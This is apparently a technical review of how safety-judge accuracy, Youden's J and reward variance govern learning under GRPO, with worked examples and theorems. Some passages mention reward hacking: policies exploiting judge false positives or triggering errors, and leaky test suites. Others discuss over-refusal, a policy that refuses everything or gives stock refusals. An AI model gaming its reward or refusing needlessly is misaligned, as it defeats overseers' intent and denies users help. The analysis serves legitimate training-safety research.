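# Reward-Model Accuracy and Reward Variance as Predictors of Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning

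## How a judge's scores become a policy update

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model writes responses to a prompt, a scorer rates them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers run this loop after the main phase of training to improve a model at mathematics or code, or to make it less willing to help with harm. When the goal is to reduce harm, the scorer is often another model, called a safety judge, because there are too many responses for people to rate. Even the small experiments in *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) produced 76,800 responses per training run.

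The more accurate of two safety judges does not always train the safer model, although developers usually choose between judges by comparing their accuracy on a labelled test set. The arithmetic of a single training step is enough to show how a judge that is right 90% of the time can provide no training signal while one that is right 80% of the time provides some.

### The parts of the loop

The policy is the language model under training. A reward model gives each response a numerical score; developers usually train it on pairs of responses that people have ranked. A judge is a classifier or a prompted language model whose verdict, or the probability behind the verdict, serves as the score. Verifier is the broadest term and covers any checker that assigns a reward. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies of verifier errors, includes programs that compare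 an answer with a key, test suites that run submitted code, and language models that act as judges.

All of these stand in for the ground-truth reward, the score the designer intends. The training algorithm never has access to it, and the designer has to choose what it should be. Gupta and Joshi point out that a correct answer reached through flawed steps counts as a success if the designer cares about answers, but as a failure if the designer cares about reasoning. A similar problem arises in safety. The main judge used by Lee and colleagues, a commercial product named Jev, estimates the probability that a response meaningfully helps to cause harm. A policy that refused every request would score perfectly on this measure, so Lee and colleagues used a different reward on harmless prompts, one that penalises refusals.

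### One step of GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the algorithm behind most of the experiments in this field. One step goes as follows.

The algorithm takes a prompt and samples a group of responses to it from the current policy. Lee and colleagues sampled 8; *DAPO* (2025), a description of an open training system by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, used 16. The judge scores each response. The algorithm then subtracts the group's mean score from each response's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the response's advantage:

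$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Older algorithms train a second large network to predict how well the policy should do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that network would need.

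The update raises the probability of responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage. Clipping limits the change. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a fixed fraction, commonly 20%, in the direction set by the advantage, moving it further does not increase the training objective. Many recipes also include a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's outputs diverge from those of a frozen reference model. *DAPO* omits this penalty on the grounds that training for long chains of reasoning has to take the model far from where it began.

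Suppose the prompt is a request for help with a crime, and the policy produces seven refusals and one response that provides the help. The judge scores each refusal 1 and the harmful response 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is √(0.875 × 0.125), about 0.33. Each refusal gets an advantage of (1 − 0.875)/0.33, about +0.38, and the harmful response gets (0 − 0.875)/0.33, about −2.65. The rarer outcome gets the advantage that is larger in magnitude, so if the policy had complied seven times and refused once, the single refusal would have received +2.65.

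If the judge mistakenly scores the harmful response in the same group as safe, all eight rewards are 1, the mean is 1, and every advantage is 0/(0 + ε) = 0. This one error removes both the penalty on the harmful response and the reinforcement of the seven refusals. If all eight responses are instead refusals and the judge wrongly flags one as harmful, that refusal receives the full penalty, an advantage of −2.65.

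Standard GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which preserves the pattern of scores within a group but removes their scale. This matters when a judge returns probabilities. If the scores were 0.99 and 0.93 instead of 1 and 0, the advantages would still be +0.38 and −2.65 (ignoring ε). The rescaling helps when a judge separates good responses from bad ones by a small but meaningful margin. It is a drawback when eight sound refusals get probabilities that differ in the third decimal place, because the algorithm inflates those differences to almost the same size as differences between refusal and real harm. Dr. GRPO, a variant of the algorithm, omits the division.

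### Groups without signal

A group whose responses all receive the same reward is a group without signal. The scores might be eight 1s or eight 0s; either way every advantage is zero and the judge contributes nothing to the update. (A KL penalty, if there is one, still pulls the policy towards the reference model.)

Such groups are common, and they become more common as training succeeds. *DAPO* reports that the share of mathematics prompts on which every sampled answer was correct kept rising during training. It discards groups in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and keeps sampling until the batch is full of mixed groups. Adding this filter to four earlier changes raised the score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 42 to 50. This was the largest gain from any single change, though it may partly depend on the order in which the changes were added.

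The numbers are more extreme for safety. Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct twice with the same judge. One run used the judge's probability of harmlessness as the reward, and the other converted that probability to 1 or 0 at a threshold of 0.5. With the binary reward, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts gave no training signal. With the probability, 70–75% gave none, which is still high, presumably because many of the returned values round to the same number. Each training step used 32 prompts, about 13 of them harmful, since harmful prompts made up 40% of the pool. The binary reward therefore left roughly one harmful-prompt group per step with a training signal, and the probability left three or four.

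### Accuracy, Youden's J and reward variance

For a reward model, accuracy usually means pairwise accuracy, which is the share of response pairs that the model ranks in the same order as the ground-truth reward. For a judge that sorts responses into safe and harmful, accuracy is the share of labels that are correct.

Label accuracy lumps together two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a bad response rewarded as good, which for a safety judge means harm passed as safe. A false negative is a good response scored as bad, a safe response flagged. The false-positive rate is the share of *harmful* responses that the judge passes, and the false-negative rate is the share of *safe* responses that it flags. (Work on content moderation often makes "harmful" the positive class, which swaps the two names.) Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing, combines them:

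$$J = 1 - \text{false-positive rate} - \text{false-negative rate}$$

A perfect judge has J = 1. At J = 0, the judge's verdicts carry no information about harm, and below 0, the judge flags harmless cases at a higher rate than harmful ones. J is the same whichever class is called "positive".

Reward variance measures how far apart the scores lie. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to responses sampled from the current policy for one prompt. This equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two independently sampled responses. If rewards are either 1 or 0 and a response earns 1 with probability q, the variance is q(1 − q), which peaks at 0.25 when q is one half.

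Pairwise accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are. A reward model that gives every good response 0.51 and every bad one 0.50 has the same pairwise accuracy as one that gives 1 and 0. But if half the policy's responses are good, the first model's reward variance is 0.000025 and the second's is 0.25. Multiplying the first model's scores by 100 would make the variances equal, so Razin and colleagues normalise scores across reward models before comparing variances. They prove that low reward variance slows learning however accurate the reward model is. Their proof applies to the training objective before GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group.

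### A judge that always answers "safe"

Label accuracy is misleading when harmful responses are rare, as they are in most collections. If 900 of 1,000 responses are safe, a judge that labels every response "safe" has an accuracy of 90%. Its false-positive rate is 100% and its false-negative rate is zero, so J = 0. Since every response gets the same reward, the reward variance is zero and no group provides a training signal.

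A second judge errs on 20% of the safe responses and 20% of the harmful ones. It gets 720 + 80 = 800 right, an accuracy of 80%, which is ten points lower than the useless judge's. Its J is 1 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.6. Of the 260 responses it flags, 180 are safe. Even so, a safe response earns 0.8 on average and a harmful one 0.2, and a policy can learn from that gap of 0.6, which is J. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that when errors are random, the sign of J determines whether GRPO improves the policy or degrades it.

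The next table adds a perfect judge and one that scores by coin flip. We assume a single prompt to which the policy gives a harmful response one time in ten, groups of eight responses, and independent judging errors.

| Judge | Accuracy | J | Reward variance | Groups without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| Always "safe" | 90% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 20% errors both ways | 80% | 0.6 | 0.19 | 9% |
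| Coin flip | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | under 1% |

The coin flip has the highest reward variance in the table and almost never leaves a group without signal, but the policy learns nothing useful from it. The judge with 20% errors has twice the variance of the perfect judge, and the excess comes from its mistakes. Variance measures only the size of the differences in reward, so J is needed to measure how closely they track harm. A developer who picked judges by variance alone would do worse than one who picked by accuracy.

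Judges in actual use show a milder form of the same reversal. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compared two judges at Meta on 1,000 labelled responses, 83 of them violations. The first judge missed 20 violations and wrongly flagged 133 acceptable responses. The second missed 36 and wrongly flagged 69. The first had the higher J, 0.61 to 0.49, but the second had the higher accuracy, 0.90 to 0.85, because most responses were acceptable and false alarms therefore made up most of the errors.

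Collot and colleagues were interested in judges that measure how often different models misbehave. For these judges, J is the fraction of the true difference between two models that the judge reports on average. If one model's true violation rate exceeds another's by 10 points, a judge with J = 0.6 will on average report a difference of 6 points. They recommend balanced accuracy, which is (J + 1)/2 and so ranks judges exactly as J does. Both measures weight the two error rates equally, so neither shows whether a developer should worry more about missed harm or needless refusal. Collot and colleagues acknowledge this and advise looking at the two rates separately as well.

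### Reward variance, gradient noise and judge error

"Variance" has an older and more common meaning in reinforcement learning, which Razin and colleagues warn against confusing with reward variance. The algorithm estimates each update from a handful of sampled responses, and a different handful would give a somewhat different update. The spread between these estimates is gradient noise. Developers want to reduce it and can do so by sampling more responses, but this doesn't change the reward variance for that prompt.

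Low reward variance can weaken the gradient signal and also make the estimate of it less reliable. When all the responses in a group receive the same reward, that group contributes nothing to the update. If this happens to many groups in a batch, the update depends on the few that remain, and *DAPO* notes that this can make the gradient noisier.

Judge error is disagreement with the ground-truth reward, and it can occur at any level of reward variance. Variance is zero when a perfect judge scores a prompt where all of the policy's responses are safe, and also when the always-"safe" judge scores one where all of them are harmful. The two cases look identical from the rewards alone, so the 92% of groups without signal that Lee and colleagues counted is not by itself evidence of a bad judge. With groups of eight, a perfect 1-or-0 judge would also leave 92% of groups without signal if only 1%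 of the policy's responses were harmful.

### Fixed test sets and the policy's own responses

Benchmarks compute accuracy on a fixed dataset, whose responses typically come from other models. Training applies the judge only to on-policy responses, which the current policy generates from the training prompts. Razin and colleagues observe that benchmark accuracy may be misleading if the two sets of prompts and responses differ much. Reward variance is even harder to estimate from a benchmark because it depends on both the judge and the policy. A judge may give widely different scores to a weaker policy's responses but nearly the same score to all of a stronger policy's responses.

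A judge's error rates can also change with the model it judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that accepted 32% of bad responses from a weak generator but 83% of those from a strong one. This compares different generators rather than one policy during reinforcement learning, and they caution that nobody has directly measured how far fixed test sets understate the false positives that a policy can exploit in training. The calculation by Collot and colleagues assumes that a judge's error rates stay the same across models.

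A policy under training also differs from a static population of models because the judge's past scores have shaped it. If the harmful responses that a judge passes share a feature, the updates will favour that feature, and the policy may produce it more often. A test set assembled beforehand can reveal this weakness in the judge, but only responses sampled during training can show whether the policy has moved towards it.

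## The proofs that low reward variance slows learning

Reward variance affects learning speed because of the way a language model turns numbers into probabilities. The network computes a raw number, called a logit, for each option, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one. Training moves the logits. The simplest kind of policy to analyse has one logit for each complete response. If we leave out the KL penalty, the gradient of the expected reward with respect to the logit of response y is

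$$\pi(y)\,[\,r(y) - V\,]$$

where π(y) is the probability of the response, r(y) is its score and V is the policy's average score on the prompt. The larger the gradient, the further a training step moves the logit.

Suppose a policy has two possible responses to a prompt, one good and one bad, each with probability one half. A scorer that gives them 1 and 0 has an average of 0.5, so the gradient for the good response is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A second scorer that gives them 0.51 and 0.49 ranks them the same way and so has the same accuracy, but the gradient is only 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. With the same step size, the policy follows the same path under both scorers but takes fifty times as long under the second.

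Multiplying the second scorer's output by fifty would fix this, but other cases are harder to fix. For example, a scorer might give 1 to a refusal with a helpful alternative, 0.98 to a curt refusal and −1 to gibberish. It ranks all three responses correctly and uses the full range from −1 to 1. But if the policy never writes gibberish, only the 0.02 difference between the two refusals affects training.

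### Vanishing gradients

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general version of this for policies that write token by token and share their parameters across all responses. For scores between −1 and 1, the size of the gradient for a prompt is at most

$$6\,L\,J \cdot (\text{standard deviation of the reward})^{2/3}$$

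where L is the length of the response and J measures how strongly the logits react to changes in the network's parameters.

The proof divides responses into two groups by how far their scores lie from the average. By Chebyshev's inequality, the responses whose scores lie more than c from the average have a total probability of at most the variance divided by c². These responses can have a large effect on the gradient, but their rarity limits their contribution. Shifting probability among the remaining, more common responses changes the expected score by at most about 2c. Setting c near the cube root of the variance balances the two contributions and produces the exponent in the bound.

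The bound does not depend on the average reward, so a policy whose responses are all equally bad gets as little gradient as one whose responses are all equally good. Razin, Zhou and colleagues expect problems when training is meant to reverse an existing behaviour, because the model's likely responses may then all have about the same low reward. They prove a similar bound for PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO was developed from.

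Adam, the standard optimiser, does not solve the problem. It rescales the gradient of a whole batch, so a prompt with little reward variance still contributes almost nothing compared with the other prompts. Raising the learning rate has the same limitation. On NarrativeQA, a question-answering dataset, reinforcement learning with default settings reached an average training reward of 0.10, and three higher learning rates all did worse. Supervised finetuning on example answers beforehand, which changed the policy but not the reward function, raised the result to 0.54. Finetuning on 1% of the labelled inputs for 40% of the usual steps was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase.

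These results could also be explained by the policy never sampling a good answer. Razin, Zhou and colleagues tested this explanation with small classification tasks, where they could compute the exact gradient by checking the reward of every label. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several arbitrary labels per input, and then rewarded a single label. When that label was outside the original set, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time, even with exact gradients, while supervised finetuning reached one quickly. The models were small by current standards (the language tasks used GPT-2 and T5-base), but the controlled tests make it hard to attribute the whole effect to poor sampling.

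### Theorem 1: low variance at the start means a slow run

A small initial gradient alone does not prove that training will be slow, because the policy might start on a nearly flat stretch of the objective that becomes steep after a few steps. Razin and colleagues rule this out in the 2025 paper by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective vanish along with the gradient, so the slope cannot increase quickly.

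Their argument tracks the reward variance during training. Let v be its average over the training prompts (with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward), and let J now be the largest sensitivity reached during the run. They show that

$$\frac{dv}{dt} \le 24\,L^2 J^2\, v^{4/3}$$

When v is small, its growth rate is even smaller. Solving the inequality shows that v can't become large before a time of $v_0^{-1/3}/(8L^2J^2)$, where $v_0$ is the initial variance. Well before then, the gradient is small, and the parameters and the policy's behaviour stay close to where they started.

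It follows that the time needed to raise the expected reward on any prompt by a fixed amount is at least a constant times $v_0^{-1/3}$ (Theorem 1). The constant depends on the size of the increase, the response length, the sensitivity J and the strength of the KL penalty. Because the proof bounds how far the parameters can move, the theorem holds for the ground-truth reward as well as for the reward model's own score.

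The exponent makes this a fairly weak guarantee. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises the minimum time only tenfold. In the example with two responses, the variance falls 2,500-fold, from 0.25 to 0.0001, and the theorem's minimum rises about fourteenfold, while the true time rises fiftyfold. When the variance is low because the correct answer is rare, the delay can be worse. For a simple linear model, Razin, Zhou and colleagues prove that the time grows at least in proportion to one over the variance, so a 2,500-fold drop could mean a 2,500-fold delay. Supervised finetuning in the same setting slows down only logarithmically.

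### Theorem 2: a perfect ranking can teach slowly

A reward model with almost any accuracy can have low or high reward variance. Theorem 2 shows that, for any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which the ground-truth reward takes arbitrarily long to rise, and an almost completely inaccurate one under which it rises quickly.

The reward model that slows training ranks every response correctly but gives nearly the same score to all the responses the policy is likely to write. Shrinking the differences between these scores further makes training arbitrarily slow.

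The fast reward model gives one response, whose ground-truth reward is well above the policy's average, a far higher score than any other, and ranks all the other pairs in the wrong order. With N possible responses, the chosen one appears in N − 1 of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the accuracy is at most 2/N, or 0.2% for 1,000 responses. The policy still improves because its probability shifts to the high-scoring response, and the order of the others soon stops mattering.

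The guaranteed learning time with the fast reward model is proportional to one over the initial probability of the chosen response, provided that the KL penalty is weak enough. Learning is quick if the policy initially writes that response a tenth of the time, but a language model may give any particular long response so little probability that the guarantee is useless in practice. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the initial policy needs to be somewhat competent. The theorem still holds when the guaranteed time is long, because the slow reward model can always be made slower.

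The inaccurate scorer is also unusual because it gets only the top response right. Ordinary inaccurate scorers make mistakes at the top too, and then training shifts the policy's probability toward a bad response. So the theorem gives no reason to prefer inaccurate scorers. Its full version covers almost any pair of accuracy levels and shows that both slow and fast scorers exist at almost every level. Experiments are needed to show how often real reward models resemble either construction.

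### Theorem 3: the better reward model depends on the policy

Theorem 3 starts with two good responses, A and B. One reward model gives a high score to A and the same low score to every other response. The other does the same for B. There are also two kinds of initial policy, with equal expected ground-truth reward. The first kind generates A with reasonable probability and almost never generates B, and the second kind does the reverse.

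Suppose the first kind of policy writes B with probability 1/T², where T is large. The reward model that favours B then has variance of about 1/T² on this policy and standard deviation of about 1/T. In this setting the gradient is no larger than the standard deviation, so learning takes time at least proportional to T. With the reward model that favours A, the same policy learns in a time that does not depend on T. The second kind of policy learns slowly with the reward model that favours A and quickly with the one that favours B.

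Any leaderboard that ranks these two reward models without reference to a policy will therefore be wrong for one of the policies. The construction is artificial, but the situation is familiar. A reward model may be good at distinguishing between responses that a particular policy no longer generates or does not yet generate.

### How far the proofs reach

All three theorems assume that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow. Real training takes finite steps and estimates the gradient from a few samples. Low reward variance probably does more harm in real training, because sampling noise can obscure a small gradient. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with sampled gradients on ordinary language models agree with the theory.

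Theorems 2 and 3 also assume a tabular policy, which has a separate logit for each complete response. Such a policy can't generalise, so learning to refuse one request for a weapon recipe doesn't change the chance that it refuses a reworded request. A neural network shares parameters between prompts, so training on prompts whose responses get well-separated scores could improve its behaviour on prompts whose responses get nearly equal scores. Theorem 1 does apply to neural networks, and it allows for this effect because it depends on the *average* variance over the training prompts. It also allows the sensitivity J to grow during training, which would weaken the bound. Razin and colleagues accept that this could happen in theory but see no sign in their experiments that it makes up for low variance.

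The theorems give a minimum time under low variance and promise nothing under high variance, which even a coin-flip judge can produce.

Accuracy matters more in longer training runs than Theorem 2 alone would suggest. As training goes on, the policy eventually starts producing responses that the reward model overrates, and the ground-truth reward can start to fall, a failure known as reward hacking. Razin and colleagues write that more accurate reward models are usually less susceptible to this, and that Theorem 2 applies to the short runs that developers use partly to avoid it.

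Accuracy also matters more when there is no gradient. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N responses to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A perfectly accurate reward model always picks the response that the ground-truth reward would have picked, so no other reward model can do better. The scorer that gives 0.51 and 0.49 works exactly as well here as the one that gives 1 and 0. (The proof covers only perfect accuracy. It does not show that a reward model with 90% accuracy beats one with 80%.)

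### What GRPO's division changes

Standard GRPO's division removes the scale of the scores. In a group with equal numbers of good and bad responses, the scorer that gives 0.51 and 0.49 produces advantages of +1 and −1, just like the one that gives 1 and 0, so it no longer has a fiftyfold disadvantage. The division also removes the problem with the scorer that used most of its range on gibberish, because GRPO divides separately for each prompt and uses only the responses that the policy wrote.

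Reward variance can also be low because one kind of response is rare, and dividing by the standard deviation helps less then. The following table adds a third case, in which the scores are 1 and 0 but the policy writes the good response only 1% of the time. The last three columns give the expected gradient for the logit of the good response without division, with division by the exact standard deviation, and with division by the standard deviation of a sampled group of eight responses.

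| Chance of good response | Scores | Reward variance | No division | Exact division | Groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 and 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 50% | 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| 1% | 1 and 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 | 0.099 | 0.026 |

Dividing by the standard deviation fully closes the gap between the second scorer and the first. It helps far less when good responses are rare, because 92% of groups of eight contain no good response and so have no reward differences to divide. When a group contains one good response, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division only triples that response's advantage.

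The reward model in Theorem 2 slows learning because the gaps between its scores are small. GRPO's division fixes this if the gaps are real and the constant ε is small enough. The slow reward model in Theorem 3 gives the same score to nearly everything the policy writes, so there are almost no gaps for the division to enlarge. Both reward models can still slow learning in variants that leave out the division, such as Dr. GRPO.

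Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, give a reason why the division can matter for training. Their theory treats the expected GRPO gradient as the ordinary gradient divided by the reward's standard deviation, which gives each prompt its own step size. They prove that the curvature of the objective for a prompt is at most proportional to its reward variance. Where the variance is low, the objective has a small gradient but also little curvature, so a large step is safe. Razin and colleagues use much the same fact to show that a small gradient stays small. Training is then slow with a fixed step size, but an algorithm that adapts its step size can take larger steps where the curvature is low.

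Under their assumptions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than the version that doesn't divide by the standard deviation if the reward's standard deviation, averaged over prompts and training steps, is below 0.4. With rewards of 1 or 0, a single prompt meets that condition when the policy succeeds on it less than 20% or more than 80% of the time. The assumptions are strong: exact gradients, one correct answer per question, and no interference between what the policy learns on different prompts. In experiments on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, models with 1.5 billion parameters did better when training divided by each prompt's own standard deviation than when it divided by a single global value or didn't divide at all. With 7 billion parameters, the three methods were statistically indistinguishable, which Ge and colleagues attribute to smaller differences in variance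 between prompts.

The same division has the drawback of enlarging updates on prompts that the policy has almost mastered. If the policy succeeds with probability p and rewards are 1 or 0, GRPO multiplies the ordinary gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 99%. Hernandez, Koo and colleagues (2026) found in *SoftmaxGRPO* that 36% of GRPO's gradient budget on GSM8K went to prompts with success rates of 90% or more.

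They propose passing the scores through a softmax instead of dividing by the standard deviation. This reduced the share to 10% and raised accuracy from 73.5% to 75.8%. The gains on two other reasoning tasks were under one percentage point, so the results are at most suggestive evidence against GRPO's weighting. A developer training a model for safety might want the extra weight on nearly mastered prompts, because the rare harmful responses to them may be what training is meant to remove.

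The softmax also makes advantages depend again on the size of score differences. At a temperature of 0.1, one of the settings that Hernandez and colleagues used, a pair of responses with scores of 1 and 0 gets advantages of about ±1, while a pair with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 gets about ±0.1. So whether a reward model with closely spaced scores slows learning depends on how the training algorithm computes advantages, as well as on the reward model and the policy.

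### Small differences and judge noise

Dividing by a small standard deviation enlarges the differences between scores, whether they come from quality or noise. Suppose a judge's scores contain random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001. In a group where half the responses are good and score around 0.51, and half are bad and score around 0.49, differences in quality account for 99% of the variance. In a group of eight equally good responses, noise accounts for all of it. After the division, the advantages in both groups have a typical size of 1. Without the division, the advantages in the second group would be about a tenth the size of those in the first, and about 1/500 the size of those in a group with scores of 1 and 0.

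In *RAGEN-2*, a study of reinforcement learning for AI agents, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about gradient noise. Under GRPO's division, the minimum expected squared error of a prompt's estimated gradient is inversely proportional to both the reward variance and the number of sampled responses, other things being equal. A prompt with a hundredth of the variance would therefore need a hundred times as many samples to reach the same minimum.

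Razin and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, warning that multiplying all the scores by a constant would raise the reward variance but also amplify the noise in the sampled gradient. In their preliminary experiments, doing so did not change their findings. GRPO's division applies such a multiplier to each prompt separately, and the multiplier is largest where the scores differ least.

One option is to divide by a standard deviation computed over the whole batch, as *C-GRPO* (2026) does (its stated reason is that its groups vary in size). Suppose half the groups in a batch have scores of 1 and 0 and the other half have 0.51 and 0.49, with good and bad responses equally common. The advantages are then about ±1.4 in the first half and ±0.03 in the second. Jitter on well-matched responses no longer gets a full-sized update, but neither does a small difference that reflects real quality.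 The fiftyfold gap has returned, so the original argument about variance applies again. The experiments by Ge and colleagues suggest that a global divisor hurts small models, though they used answer-matching rewards, which have no such jitter. With a noisy safety judge, the global divisor could easily work better.

No choice of divisor can help groups in which every response gets the same reward. DAPO discards these groups. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) examines adding artificial responses with a reward of zero to groups in which every response is correct. With eight correct responses and one added zero, each correct response gets an advantage of 0.33 instead of 0. With eight added zeros, it gets 0.97, and the advantage keeps growing as more zeros are added. But a larger advantage did not lead to better performance. The added zeros create variance without adding any information about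 the eight real responses, which all still receive the same advantage.

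## The mathematics of random judge errors under GRPO

When a judge returns only 1 or 0, each error gives full reward to a bad response or no reward to a good one. GRPO can still learn from a judge that makes many such errors if they are random. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is truly good or bad, and not on its topic, its wording or the judge's other verdicts in the group.

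### The group mean removes the false-positive rate

Let the true reward be 1 for a good response and 0 for a bad one. The judge gives a bad response a 1 with a probability equal to its false-positive rate. It gives a good response a 1 with a probability of one minus its false-negative rate, which is the same as the false-positive rate plus J. (J is Youden's J from here on, not the sensitivity in the proofs above.) Both cases fit one equation:

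$$\text{expected observed reward} = \text{false-positive rate} + J \times \text{true reward}$$

The false-positive rate adds the same amount to every response's expected score and therefore to the group mean, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean. As Gupta and Joshi note, this leaves the true signal multiplied by J.

A judge that passes 30% of bad responses and flags 10% of good ones has J = 0.6. Good responses score 0.9 on average and bad ones 0.3. If 90% of a policy's responses are good, the overall average is 0.84, so good responses score 0.06 above it on average and bad ones 0.54 below. With a perfect judge, these differences would be +0.1 and −0.9, so the judge's errors shrink both to 0.6 of their correct size. A judge that passes 40% of bad responses and never flags a good one also has J = 0.6 and produces the same differences, +0.06 and −0.54.

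Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, stops there. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO* that its expected gradient under random errors is exactly J times the gradient under a perfect judge. Standard GRPO goes on to divide by σ, the standard deviation of the observed rewards. The average advantage of a good response then exceeds that of a bad one by an amount that Rad and colleagues derive:

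$$\text{advantage gap} = \frac{J}{\sigma}$$

The gap is 1.6 for the first judge in the example, 2.5 for the second and 3.3 for a perfect judge. The first two judges have the same J, but the first judge's false alarms on the many good responses raise σ more than the second judge's extra misses on the few bad ones.

### Learning, drift and anti-learning

Rad and colleagues use the gap to predict how the probability of a bad response, p, changes over training on one prompt. In the simplest version of their model, a single logit controls whether the response is good or bad. The expected push on this logit is p(1 − p) times the advantage gap, and a given push changes p by a further factor of p(1 − p). With a learning rate η, this gives

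$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

As long as the policy writes both kinds of response, every factor on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether p rises or falls. If J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns. If J is zero, the judge has no systematic effect, and only sampling noise moves the policy. If J is below zero, p rises towards 1, which Rad and colleagues call anti-learning. If p is exactly 1, it stays there however good the judge is, because the policy never writes a good response to reinforce.

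The fuller model splits good and bad responses into several kinds. Learning is slower when the bad responses are spread over many kinds. Among the good responses, the kind most probable at the start crowds out the rest, even if the judge is perfect. For a safety policy, this could mean that a stock refusal displaces more useful safe answers that the judge scores just as highly.

The equation treats σ as exact, but GRPO estimates it from a small group of responses. Estimating σ does not change the direction of learning, because when J is positive and errors are independent, a response scored 1 is more likely to be good than a response scored 0, regardless of the other responses in the group.

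A similar analysis applies to judges that return graded scores. *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) models the judge's error as independent Gaussian noise added to the true score. Subtracting the group mean removes any leniency shared across the group but leaves most of the noise. In a group of eight, if the noise has the same standard deviation as the true scores, a response whose true score is one standard deviation from the mean gets an advantage with the wrong sign about 14% of the time. If the noise is twice as large, this rises to about 30%. Sign errors are more common for responses closer to the mean.

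### How much random errors slow training

Rad and colleagues report that when J is above zero, noise changes how quickly the policy improves but not where it ends up. In their example, training with a judge with J = 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one.

Under the paper's own equation, the factor of two holds only in some cases. The next table shows how many times slower learning is, at a given moment, with each of two J = 0.5 judges than with a perfect judge. One judge passes every good response and half of the bad ones, and the other passes half of the good responses and none of the bad ones. We calculated the figures ourselves, using the equation above for large groups and averaging over all possible groups for groups of eight.

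| Bad responses | False positives only, large groups | False negatives only, large groups | False positives only, groups of eight | False negatives only, groups of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 3.3 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 |

Judge errors do the most damage when they fall on the kind of response the policy writes most often. If a policy fails most coding problems, false positives do more harm than false negatives, as Rad and colleagues found when they trained such a policy. But false alarms slow learning more than missed harm does when a safety policy already refuses nearly every harmful request.

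The tenfold slowdown arises because dividing by the standard deviation speeds up training so much under a perfect judge when bad responses are rare. In large groups, p then shrinks in proportion to 1/t² under a perfect judge, but only in proportion to 1/t under a judge that sometimes flags good responses. Cutting bad responses from 1% to 0.01% therefore takes ten times as long as the previous hundredfold cut with a perfect judge, and a hundred times as long with the imperfect one. Groups of eight remove most of the perfect judge's advantage, as they do when good responses are rare, so "roughly twice" is a fair summary of the slowdown for the small groups that developers use.

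Most developers train for a fixed number of steps, so slower learning leaves them with a worse model. Rad and colleagues stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs still trailed the clean one, and they take no position on where the curves would have ended.

The claim about the endpoint also depends on J staying above zero on each prompt as the policy changes. The equation gives the direction of learning only at one moment, so a judge that is informative about the policy's early responses could become misleading about later ones. Rad and colleagues allow for this in their theory but keep the error rates fixed in their experiments. The assumption fails if the policy can learn to trigger the errors.

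A preregistered study, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), tested the prediction with naturally occurring errors by training on programming tasks whose test suites accept some wrong programs. Since J was above zero, the theory predicts that these wrongly accepted programs should not spread and should eventually disappear. Their share fell in one of three model families and stayed flat in the other two, even in a follow-up run twice as long. The lack of an increase in any family supports the theory on direction. The flat shares could mean that the decline was too slow to detect, or that the errors of real test suites are not random enough for the theory to apply.

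### Why a KL penalty turns lost speed into a worse endpoint

El Mansouri and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They prove that random errors make GRPO converge to a strictly lower success rate than it would with a perfect judge.

The difference lies in the KL penalty, which pulls the policy back towards the reference model. Rad and colleagues leave it out of their main result and their experiments. El Mansouri and colleagues include it with a fixed weight β, and assume that each iteration finds the best policy for the current advantages and penalty. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, their update is

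$$\text{new odds of a good response} = \text{reference odds} \times e^{\,J/(\beta\sigma)}$$

The exponent is the advantage gap divided by the weight of the penalty. Noise shrinks the gap but doesn't change the penalty, so the policy settles closer to the reference model. Rad and colleagues also find an endpoint between the reference model and perfection when they add a KL penalty to their equation and J is positive, so the two papers agree once their assumptions match. El Mansouri and colleagues also prove that the policy still ends up better than the reference model whenever J is positive.

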